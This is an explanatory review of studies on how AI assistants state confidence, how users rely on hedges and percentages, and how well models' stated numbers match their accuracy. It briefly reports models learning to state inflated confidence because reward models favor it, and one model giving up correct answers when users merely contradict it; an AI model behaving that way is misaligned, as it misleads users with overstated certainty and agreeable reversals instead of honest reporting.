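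Collins and Mandel explain the pattern by directionality. "Unlikely" steers the listener away from the stock and "a 20% chance" doesn't, so the word is clearer advice and gets more credit when it turns out well and more blame when it doesn't. Their second experiment supports this account, since participants found that words conveyed the implied recommendation more clearly than the probability, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly than the recommendation.

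The result could give forecasters an incentive to use words instead of numbers. A well-calibrated adviser would gain more credit by saying "unlikely" than "20%" four times out of five, and lose more the fifth time. If the effects carried over to a long series of forecasts, the adviser would have a better reputation with "unlikely", although "20%" is more informative. This is speculative, because the experiment covered only one imaginary forecast per person. Still, the result suggests that credibility is a poor reason for choosing a format. Collins and Mandel advise experts to give the forecast as a number and argue for any recommendation separately.

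### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested how expressing uncertainty about present facts, in numbers or in words, affects trust. They ran four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In one text, an official report put British unemployment at 1,484,000. Some participants saw only that figure. Others also saw either a range, 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

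| Effect compared with the bare figure (*d*, four online experiments combined) | Numeric range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seems | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

A range barely reduced trust in the source, and even the verbal statement reduced it only slightly. In an experiment on migration statistics, people with negative views of immigration trusted the figures less overall but reacted to the added uncertainty much like everyone else. On the BBC site, adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the rate seem less certain without measurably changing trust in it or in the statisticians.

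The comparison between formats is complicated because the range gives readers more information than the sentence. The range shows that the true figure is probably within 5% of the estimate, while "somewhat higher or lower" sets no limit. Readers of the sentence had good reason to trust the figure less, so part of the advantage of numbers comes from this extra information. However, when van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, readers found the figure about as uncertain as before. Mild words could go unnoticed too, and people found "an estimated 116,000" no less certain than "116,000".

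People seem to dislike advisers who lack confidence, rather than uncertain advice itself. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event and then rated it or chose between two advisers. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but didn't rate advisers lower for giving a range, a numeric probability or a statement that one outcome was "more likely" than another. Given a direct choice, they were more likely to pick the adviser whose advice was uncertain. However, they disliked it when otherwise confident advisers added the word "probably", according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*.

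"I'm not sure" expresses the speaker's own doubt, whereas "a 70% chance" is a statement about the passport. If people react to assistants as they do to human advisers, they will like the first kind of phrase less, and several of the stock phrases in OpenAI's 2025 guidance are of that kind.

Those ratings measured trust, while *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) measured reliance, this time with numbers only, in 12 later studies with 17,615 participants. Participants made predictions for money, mostly about sports, after seeing an adviser's best guess. In ten of the studies, the adviser was a statistical model. Half the participants saw only the guess, such as 45 total points in a football game. The others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In all but one study, people followed the advice at least slightly more often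 when it came with a range, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

This should reassure advisers who worry that they will lose their audience by being honest. The benefit to the audience is less clear, because the effect did not depend on whether the advice was good or bad. A range can make advice more persuasive without helping people choose when to follow it.

### Hedges in AI answers

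The first experiments with language models mainly tested confidence expressed in words rather than numbers. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay users could answer. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine with links to sources. A fourth group had no AI, but everyone could search the internet. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on exactly four. One group saw half of the AI's answers open with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and another saw half open with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

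| Group | Final answer agreed with the AI's | Final answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges had a statistically significant effect on agreement and accuracy. The people without AI never saw its answers, so their 58.4% agreement with it is a baseline for how often participants would have agreed by coincidence.

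Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The hedges still seem to have helped, by acting as a general warning. People in the first-person group were right about as often on answers without a hedge (74%) as on answers with one (76%), and both figures are well above the 64% for the group that saw no hedges. In an exploratory analysis, the gain came from fewer people accepting wrong answers.

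A general warning is useful when the AI is wrong half the time. If it were right 95% of the time, the same random hedges could easily do more harm than good by steering people away from right answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence that hedges reduce reliance than that they make reliance appropriate. Even the group with first-person hedges did no better than the people without AI, 93% of whom said they had searched the internet themselves.

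First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, with an average rating of 2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 without hedges. Impersonal hedges did not have this effect. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to avoid the wording that helped users most.

Small changes in wording can greatly affect whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), which also tested only words, reports how often people relied on answers with different opening phrases.

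| Opening of the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 people per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be noise, but the gap between 4% and 88% is too large for that. People treated "I'm not sure, maybe it's" almost as if the model had declined to answer, and "I'm not sure" was the most common hedge in the chat models' text in this study. If such answers are right 40% of the time, readers who ignore them miss useful leads.

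In Kim's experiment, by contrast, people still agreed with 73% of the answers that had a first-person hedge. Those participants had to choose yes or no, and a full answer with links followed the hedge. The effect of a hedge appears to depend on what follows it and on what other options the reader has.

### Long explanations

An answer can also raise or lower a reader's confidence without stating any confidence itself. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied this with 301 Americans and three models: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Participants read a question with the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The experiments tested only words, and participants did not see the model's own confidence, which the researchers computed from its token probabilities.

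When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their confidence in the answers was much less well calibrated than the models' token probabilities. On the multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated how often the models were right. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the measure used for Ash, Birch and Cedar, where guessing gives 50%, their estimates scored only 59 to 60%, while the token probabilities scored about 75 to 78%. The token probabilities therefore contained useful information that the explanations did not convey.

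Some of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked them to cover the whole range of model confidence, which left the models right only 50 to 63% of the time. Someone used to a more accurate assistant would guess too high. Current models are also far more accurate than these three, so the size of the gap may have changed.

The effect of length is more likely to persist, since it concerns readers. In a second round of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied how sure the model sounded ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and, separately, how much it wrote. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, while bare answers, which gave only the answer and the confidence phrase, had about nine. People were more confident in short explanations than in bare answers, and more confident still in long ones.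 But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a discrimination score of 54% for long explanations and 57% for bare answers. Making an assistant's answers longer may therefore lead people to believe them more without making them more accurate.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence. They set two cut-offs, so that answers with low token-based confidence were matched with "I am not sure", those in the middle with "I am somewhat sure", and those at the top with "I am sure". They kept only the ratings where the participant had seen the matching phrase. In these ratings, perceived confidence was better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better than with the ordinary explanations. However, no participant saw a whole series of matched answers, so nobody could learn that the wording was reliable.

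In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers. The matched wording left them better informed but did not make these answers more accurate, probably because they could recognize a doubtful answer but had no better one to replace it with. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Outside the experiment, they might have asked someone or looked up the answer.

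### Percentages and words compared

Few experiments have compared numbers with words as ways for a chatbot to state its confidence. Warren and colleagues ran a large one with 5,151 American adults who use AI at least monthly. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots showed a confidence rating below the answer, as a label (high or low), a percentage (85% or 30%) or a more prominent speech bubble (also high or low). Others showed source icons, alone or with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach", and a control group saw only the answer.

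Percentages got the lowest trust ratings and labels the highest, but the difference was tiny (*d* = 0.13). Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer affected trust. Most interviewees had said they preferred percentages, so preferring a format doesn't necessarily mean trusting an answer more when it uses that format.

Half of the answers were wrong, so lower trust doesn't count against percentages. A better test is whether people trusted the right answers more and the wrong ones less, and Warren and colleagues found no sign that any format did better on this. The verbal and percentage levels also may not be equivalent. Someone who sees "high confidence" might imagine 95%, and would then find 85% disappointing.

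The displays had little effect. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and that of low-confidence answers at 3.62. Steyvers and colleagues found a much stronger effect with "I am sure" and "I am not sure". The displays mostly sat below the answer, where people may have given them little weight, and the participants had no stake in the answer. They also judged only one answer, so they could not learn how reliable the confidence ratings were.

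Trust fell more after the correct answer appeared if the chatbot had expressed high confidence than if it had expressed low confidence. This is partly because high-confidence answers started with more trust. But it also matches the interviews, where people considered a wrong answer with high confidence far worse than a right answer with low confidence. One interviewee said, "I would probably not use AI again."

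Warren and colleagues measured only perceptions, so their results can't show whether a percentage or a phrase leads more people to follow right answers and reject wrong ones. None of the other AI experiments described here compares the two formats on that point.

### Which part of the answer the number describes

A long answer can contain claims that deserve different levels of confidence. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether showing these levels separately helps users. They presented uncertainty using numbers with graphics. The task was much like Kim's, with eight hard medical questions, four of which the AI answered correctly. All 192 participants had degrees and experience with language models, so they were lay users only in medicine. A quarter saw plain answers. The others saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with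 a score for each reasoning step, or the text with uncertain words shaded red.

If the shading was meant to make people more cautious, it had the opposite effect. People agreed with the AI 73% of the time when they saw shaded words, compared with 67% for plain answers. The diagram didn't change how often people agreed, but it led them to check less. They opened a link in 32% of cases instead of 56%, and searched the web in 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability without leaving the page. However, none of the displays made people more accurate, and accuracy ranged from 62% to 66% across the groups.

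The single score is the closest to an assistant that writes "70%". It had no significant effect on agreement or on checking overall, but it made people less confident in their own final answers. It also didn't make people better at telling when to rely on the AI. With plain answers, people agreed with 83% of the AI's right answers and 52% of its wrong ones. With the score, they agreed with 77% and 55%, which is slightly worse, but the difference could be due to chance.

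It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the level of detail, because each display also used a different graphic and a different method of estimating uncertainty. The researchers also deliberately didn't select answers with accurate scores, so people may have ignored the numbers partly because the numbers were not very informative.

### When the percentage is wrong

Showing people an AI's confidence as a percentage can make them more cautious about following its advice. In the experiment reported in *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), people who saw the AI's numeric confidence followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who didn't, but they also rejected more correct ones. People's confidence in themselves also mattered. Those whose self-confidence didn't match their own accuracy relied on the AI less appropriately, however accurate its stated confidence was.

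Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, found a less welcome effect, also with confidence expressed only in numbers. Participants answered yes-or-no reasoning questions and estimated how likely they were to be right. They then saw a language model's answer (from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1), with or without its stated confidence, and could revise both their answer and their estimate. Before seeing the model's answer, participants were right 66% of the time but estimated 70%, making them overconfident by four percentage points.

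Seeing the model's answer made participants about 6 to 7 points more accurate, but their confidence rose more than their accuracy. Their overconfidence grew by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's confidence. Seeing the model's confidence did not significantly improve their accuracy further. Among participants who had been unsure of their own answers, it doubled the growth in overconfidence, from 7 points to 14.

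The numbers shown on the screen help reconcile the two results. The models in Sun's experiment were heavily overconfident, and even the answers that the researchers classed as low-confidence carried figures of 80 to 90%. A reader who sees only such high figures is reassured every time and rarely warned.

Even if people get more answers right, a little extra overconfidence matters when they have to decide how much to spend on a precaution. In the passport example, the $60 express service is worth buying if the chance of losing $500 is above 12%. If the true chance is 20% but the traveler believes it is 10% because of an inflated number, the traveler saves $60 and takes on an expected loss of $100. In Sun and colleagues' formal model, the harm from overconfidence can also outweigh the benefit of more accurate answers.

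Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effect of inaccurate confidence figures by varying only the AI's stated confidence. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, choosing among three options. Participants made a first guess, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its stated confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

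| AI's average stated confidence | Adoption of its suggestions | Improvement in participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

Overstating or understating the AI's confidence by ten points removed about 40% of the benefit of having the AI. People accepted more wrong suggestions when the numbers were too high and rejected more correct ones when they were too low. Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one recognized the problem, and most of the rest thought the numbers were about right.

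The three groups also gave the AI similar trust ratings, although people followed the overconfident version's advice far more often than the underconfident version's. A survey of trust would not have shown any of this damage, which is a reason to be careful with studies that, like Warren's, measure only what people say about an answer.

Li and colleagues didn't test suggestions without percentages, so their experiment can't show whether a wrong number is worse than none. Sun's experiment suggests that a wrong number can be worse, at least when it is too high, because showing the answer alone improved accuracy just as much with less overconfidence.

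Warning users is one possible remedy. In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and showed them after each practice question whether it had been right. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognized the problem. But people trusted the AI's answers less as well as its numbers, when ideally they would have just added or subtracted about ten points. Those with the overconfident version accepted fewer wrong suggestions but rejected more right ones, and overall the warnings didn't significantly improve the results. A developer who knows that the numbers are ten points too high can correct them before users see them, so that users don't have to make an adjustment they evidently find hard.

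## Does an assistant's stated number track how often it is right?

The confidence percentages that language models state are often off by more than ten points, the error that harmed users so much in Li and colleagues' experiment. The size of the error depends on the model, the questions and how someone asks for the number. Results from small open models are a poor guide to large commercial ones.

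### A number is generated text

A model generates "70%" the same way it generates the rest of its answer, so the number need not come from an estimate of how often such answers are right. It depends on the question, the answer before it and patterns in the text the model learned from. People usually express confidence in multiples of five, as Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) note in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, and models tend to do the same.

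Later training also shapes the number. Developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant by *instruction tuning*, training it on examples of requests and good replies. They often then train it with a reward model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer. Reward models tend to give higher scores to replies that express high confidence, according to earlier work cited in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026). An assistant can therefore learn to write "95%" because it earns a higher reward, whether or not the answer is right.

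The number can still carry information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) describes work by Kumaran and colleagues, who traced the stated confidence to something the model computes while it writes the answer and found that it reflects more than the token probabilities. Researchers have to measure how much it reveals about accuracy for each model.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state calibrated confidence in its answers, which showed that training can make the stated number track accuracy. Later researchers consistently found that models without such training were overconfident, and that instruction tuning pushed their numbers further toward the top of the scale, according to Miao and Ungar's *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026). A common measure is the *calibration error*, the typical gap between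 a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right. On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by experts, the first models tested had calibration errors above 80 percentage points and were right less than 10% of the time. There was some progress by April 2025. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that these two reasoning models had much lower errors than their predecessors.

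### Four confidence signals in seven languages

Terranova's group compared the main ways of getting a confidence figure from a model in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Mandarin and Hindi. They gave 1,000 four-option questions per language to 23 small and medium-sized open models from five families. For each answer, they recorded the probability the model assigned to the letter of its chosen option and the share of ten repeated answers that agreed. They also asked the model to express its confidence as a percentage and, separately, as a hedge such as "I guess".

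A hedge has no number attached, so the researchers first measured how readers interpret hedges. They used 80 answers per language, which GPT-5 mini had written at several levels of confidence. Seven to ten native speakers of each language marked the lowest and highest chance that the AI seemed to give its answer of being right. The researchers used these judgments to build a program that compares a new hedge with similar ones to estimate how people would read it. Its estimates were off by about 7.5 percentage points on average.

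On the multiple-choice questions, the token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated answers, then hedges, then written percentages. Some of the written percentages were too low, including some below 25%, which is how often a blind guess among four options is right.

Token probabilities lost their lead on open questions. When Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options and retested some of the mid-sized models, the calibration error was 54 points for token probabilities and 49 points for hedges. Without an option letter, they had to average the probabilities of all the words in the answer, which mostly measures how fluent the text is. They did not test written percentages on open questions, so the finding that percentages are worst applies only to multiple-choice questions, which are not what most people ask an assistant.

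Instruction tuning made token probabilities and repeated answers better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but less well calibrated. But it improved the calibration of confidence written in words or numbers, probably because tuned models are better at following the instruction to state it. Larger models were also better calibrated.

These results are a problem for anyone who wants assistants to use numbers. Readers interpret numbers more consistently than any other format, but numbers were the least trustworthy signal in these models. When a stated number is wrong, its precision also gives readers a specific wrong figure.

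Part of the hedges' advantage may come from how loosely readers interpret them. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and writes "95%" on every answer, overstating its accuracy by 35 points. If it writes "I'm fairly sure" instead, and readers take that to mean 75% on average, the gap falls to 15 points, although the model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones any better. The average also hides the 30-point gap for readers who take "fairly sure" to mean 90%.

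An assistant could show users a clear percentage based on a more accurate signal than the number the model writes. The application could run the same question through the model ten times in the background and display the share of answers that agree. This would take more computing, and it would still fail when the model repeats the same falsehood.

### Confidence inside the model

A model's stated confidence can be wrong because the model has no information about its own accuracy, or because it has that information but the number it writes doesn't reflect it. Miao and Ungar looked for the second problem in Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

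As a model processes text, it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called *activations*. A *direction* is a set of weights for adding these numbers into a single score. Miao and Ungar had the models attempt each question 50 times and looked for the direction whose score best predicted the share of attempts that were right. They then looked for the direction whose score best predicted the percentage a model wrote when asked how confident it was of answering the question correctly.

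Both searches succeeded. In Qwen2.5, the first score explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, and the second explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. But the two directions were nearly at right angles. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, stayed below 0.04. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so these two are about as unrelated as chance would make them, which isn't evidence that the model deliberately keeps them apart. Miao and Ungar found much the same when they compared sets of ten directions.

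The similarity between the confidence and accuracy directions, which Miao and Ungar calculated slightly differently for this test, depended on what the prompt asked for. It was as high as +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a confidence rating. When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, it fell as low as −0.63, so activations that went with high confidence tended to go with wrong answers. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect". The name is a little misleading, because their prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The two conditions differed in the task the model was about to do.

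To close the gap, they used *steering*, which adds a multiple of a direction to the model's activations while it writes. Adding the confidence direction raises the stated number, and subtracting that direction lowers it. They estimated the model's chance of answering each question correctly from the accuracy direction, then steered the stated confidence toward that estimate.

| Model | Calibration error of the written number | Error after steering |
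|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 points | 3.7 points |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 points | 3.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.0 points | 10.7 points |

These figures are for a set of mathematics problems. Miao and Ungar summarize the improvement as four- to sevenfold, but their figures range from about three- to elevenfold. They conclude that models state bad numbers because they fail to report information they already represent, not because they lack it.

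The experiment supports the first half of that claim more firmly than the second. The activations clearly contain enough information for a better number. However, Miao and Ungar needed the correct answers to find the accuracy direction, and the model itself may not use that direction even though it predicts accuracy. Their test also requires more than faithfulness. A model that always repeats the same false answer can faithfully state 100% confidence, but their method would steer that number toward zero.

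Token probabilities were very poorly calibrated here, with errors of 68 to 75 points, but they were the best signal in Terranova's multiple-choice test. So they can't serve as a universal standard for judging the written number.

Only the developer can read a closed commercial model's activations, but anyone with access can ask the model the same question repeatedly. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) sets out a procedure for five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model answers every question 50 times, and another model groups the answers that mean the same thing. The procedure measures faithfulness as the gap between the share of answers in the largest group and the average percentage the model wrote. It counts a reply with no readable percentage as 100%, which favors a finding of overconfidence.

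### Numbers bunched near 100%

Some models state almost the same confidence every time. Cacioli asked Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, 1,000 trivia questions and had it add a confidence percentage to each answer. It was right 57% of the time but stated near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time. Its discrimination score was 55%, where 50% is chance. Gemma has the same flaw as Ash in the three-assistant example, and its stated confidence is also far too high.

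Other signals from the same model did better. A measure of how widely the model spread its probability across possible first tokens of the answer scored 70%, and classifiers trained on the activations scored between 62% and 84%. Cacioli also reports a score of 99.9% for a measure based on ten repeated answers, but users could not achieve this because the measure counts how many of the ten were right, which requires already knowing the right answer.

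Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, also tend to state high confidence in wrong answers. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per mathematics question from three small open models. The models stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, and their stated confidence was mostly high even when they were wrong.

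One of these models still bunched its numbers after training that rewarded calibration. Its calibration error fell, but its numbers got no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues explain that such training can only reinforce numbers the model writes, and a model that almost never writes "30%" gets few chances to learn when 30% is correct. The model instead learned to shift between a few high numbers until the average was about right. On a harder set of problems, its success rate was 39% lower than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 10% lower, so a user would have seen nearly the same number for a hard question as for an easy one.

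### Recent commercial models

Commercial models vary much more. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished four-option questions. It rated them by *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better.

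Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103 each. GPT-5 scored between 0.117 and 0.141, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model, did much worse, at 0.367. Nearly all the confidence levels it stated were either around 25% or above 80%, while Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole scale and tended to be underconfident.

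Five of the 15 models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. This doesn't necessarily mean they were badly calibrated, because the Brier score also penalizes a failure to tell right answers from wrong ones. Ash, which always states 70%, would score 0.21 despite its perfect calibration. But that failure alone can't explain Flash-Lite's score, which was worse than the 0.25 it would have received for stating 50% every time.

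*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) lets us compare two newer models on easier and harder tasks. Sánchez tested models on reading charts and on answering 41 questions, three times each, from a folder of made-up financial documents. The folder contained either only the files needed for the answer or those files mixed in with many irrelevant ones.

| Task | GPT-5.6-sol: stated confidence | GPT-5.6-sol: share right | Fable 5: stated confidence | Fable 5: share right |
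|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts | 97.9% | 97.1% | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Documents, relevant files only | 98.5% | 82.9% | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| Documents, all files | 97.7% | 78.9% | 88.2% | 80.5% |

GPT-5.6-sol, from OpenAI, stated about 98% confidence whatever the task, so its stated confidence matched its accuracy only on easy tasks. Fable 5, from Anthropic, was underconfident about charts, close to calibrated when given only the relevant files, and about eight percentage points overconfident when given all the files. With only the relevant files, its answers were right 95% of the time when it stated 90% or more and 65% of the time when it stated 80 to 89%, so a lower stated confidence was some warning of error.

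The real gaps are probably somewhat smaller, because the automatic grader rejected some right answers for their format, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". Accepting more formats changed 46 of nearly 1,500 verdicts, which would add about three points to each model's accuracy if the errors fell evenly. Sánchez, who works for the company Toryx and argues that people should check an AI's evidence instead of its confidence, says many confident wrong answers remained under every scoring method, though their exact share varied.

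Confidence is less reliable on questions at the edge of what models can do. In November 2026, the top model on Humanity's Last Exam was right 55% of the time, with a calibration error of 39 points. The next two were both right about 46% of the time, but their calibration errors were 20 and 51 points, according to Scale Labs. Equally accurate models can evidently differ greatly in calibration.

How well Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence matches its accuracy depends heavily on the questions. It tied for the best score in the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, where it was slightly underconfident. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was right 34% of the time with a calibration error of 46 points, according to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, which reproduces Scale's figures from February 2026. With so few right answers, an error that large must come mostly from overconfidence.

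But the exam may exaggerate the problem. Its organizers accepted only questions that had stumped several leading models, so it has many questions that tend to lead models to a plausible wrong answer. Some of the official answers may also be wrong. The same article cites an independent investigation that put the share at around 30% for text-only chemistry and biology questions. If a model confidently gives the correct answer to a question whose official answer is wrong, it is marked wrong and looks overconfident.

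Results on logical proofs fall in between. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) finds no model well calibrated, but reports average calibration errors of only 12 or 13 points for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on filling gaps in proofs. At the top level of confidence, GPT-5.2 was off by less than one point and Claude Opus 4.5 by five, so a user could have trusted those two models at that level. This was true even though Claude Opus 4.5's overall accuracy was just 41%.

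The largest gap between forecast and result comes from asking a model to predict its own success at research. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved geometry problems that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, state its chance for each, and then try to solve them. After they removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model's average forecast was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine.

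The forecasts still had some value as a ranking. The model solved four of the 17 problems with a forecast of 75% or more, and five of the other 70. The discrimination score was 71%, so a mathematician with limited time would do better to start with the highest forecasts than to choose at random. But forecasting whether weeks of work will succeed is different from judging an answer already given, so this result can't show how overconfident the same model is about passports or medicines.

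### Prompts, scales and languages

The way someone asks for a number can change it. The geometry forecasts may partly reflect the request, which asked for 100 problems with a chance of at least 50%. Nearly half of the forecasts that counted were between 50% and 59%, with an average of 52.5%, and the model solved only two of those 42 problems. If it had only 20 promising problems, the easiest way to complete the list was to add others with forecasts of about 52%.

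The scale in the ConfidenceBench prompt probably had an effect too. It ran from 0 to 100, with 25 as the value for a random guess. A quarter of the questions were about things the models could not know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Models mostly stated 25% confidence on these, but the better ones were right considerably more often than that. They seem to have used 25% to mean "I don't know", much as people use 50%.

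Direct instructions have a stronger effect. To collect examples of high and low confidence, Miao and Ungar told the models in the prompt how confident to be. The same question could then get a number below 25% with one instruction and above 75% with another. A company that builds an application can add hidden instructions to every conversation. If it tells the model to sound confident, the percentages may rise without any change in accuracy.

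Rewording a question can change how confident a model is, even when the wording doesn't mention confidence. Kissling and colleagues tested open models of up to 12 billion parameters on statements such as where a person died, each phrased in five ways. They measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible statements, so their results apply to these internal probabilities and not to written percentages. With a single phrasing, the models were usually overconfident. For most models, confidence was best calibrated when it was averaged over all five phrasings, with a phrasing counted as zero if it led to a different answer. For Gemma 3 12B, this cut the calibration error from 19 points to 5. Calibration also improved when the models had more possible answers to choose from.

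A model can abandon an answer it gave with high confidence when a user disputes it. *Certainty robustness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally stated more confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones, but was extremely susceptible to users who simply contradicted it. A user who tests an answer given with 90% confidence by saying "that's wrong" may therefore learn more about how agreeable the model is than about whether the answer was right.

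The language of the conversation affects both the model and the reader. In Terranova's study, confidence was better calibrated in English than in the other languages, though the difference from French was too small to be sure of. Lower accuracy in the other languages did not fully explain this. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the most doubtful phrases than most other groups did, and Japanese speakers read less confidence into the most confident ones. A percentage might avoid some of these differences between readers, but it would not fix the model's poorer calibration. A developer who tests an assistant only in English could publish a good calibration result that does not hold for its users in Hindi.

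## What can be checked once the outcomes are known?

Suppose an assistant says it is 90% confident that a passport will arrive before a flight, and the passport comes two days late. The miss doesn't show that the number was wrong, because a single outcome can refute only a confidence of 0% or 100%, as Foster and Hart point out in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (2021).

The late passport is still weak evidence that the assistant is overconfident. If the assistant's "90%" claims are right 90% of the time, the chance of a late passport was 10%. If they are right only 60% of the time, the chance was 40%, four times as high. The traveler therefore has some reason to trust the next "90%" less.

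Models sometimes give 100% as their confidence. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) prompted six models to add a whole number from 0 to 100 to each answer, and defined 100 as "absolute certainty". Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those were right. Checking any lower number requires a set of answers already known to be right or wrong.

### Building a reliability table

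The checker starts with a list of settled claims, each with its stated confidence and outcome, and groups them by confidence. The checker then compares the average confidence in each group with the share of claims that were true. The result is a *reliability table*, like this one for an imaginary assistant with 1,000 settled claims.

| Stated confidence | Claims | Average confidence | Share true | Gap |
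|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 100 | 55% | 52% | 3 points |
| 60–69% | 100 | 65% | 60% | 5 points |
| 70–79% | 200 | 75% | 70% | 5 points |
| 80–89% | 200 | 85% | 78% | 7 points |
| 90–100% | 400 | 95% | 85% | 10 points |

Researchers usually reduce such a table to a single calibration error, in full the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which weights each group's gap by its share of the claims:

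ECE = sum over groups of (claims in group ÷ all claims) × |share true − average confidence|

In this table, that is 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.2 points. The top group contributes 4 of those points because it is both the largest and the most overconfident.

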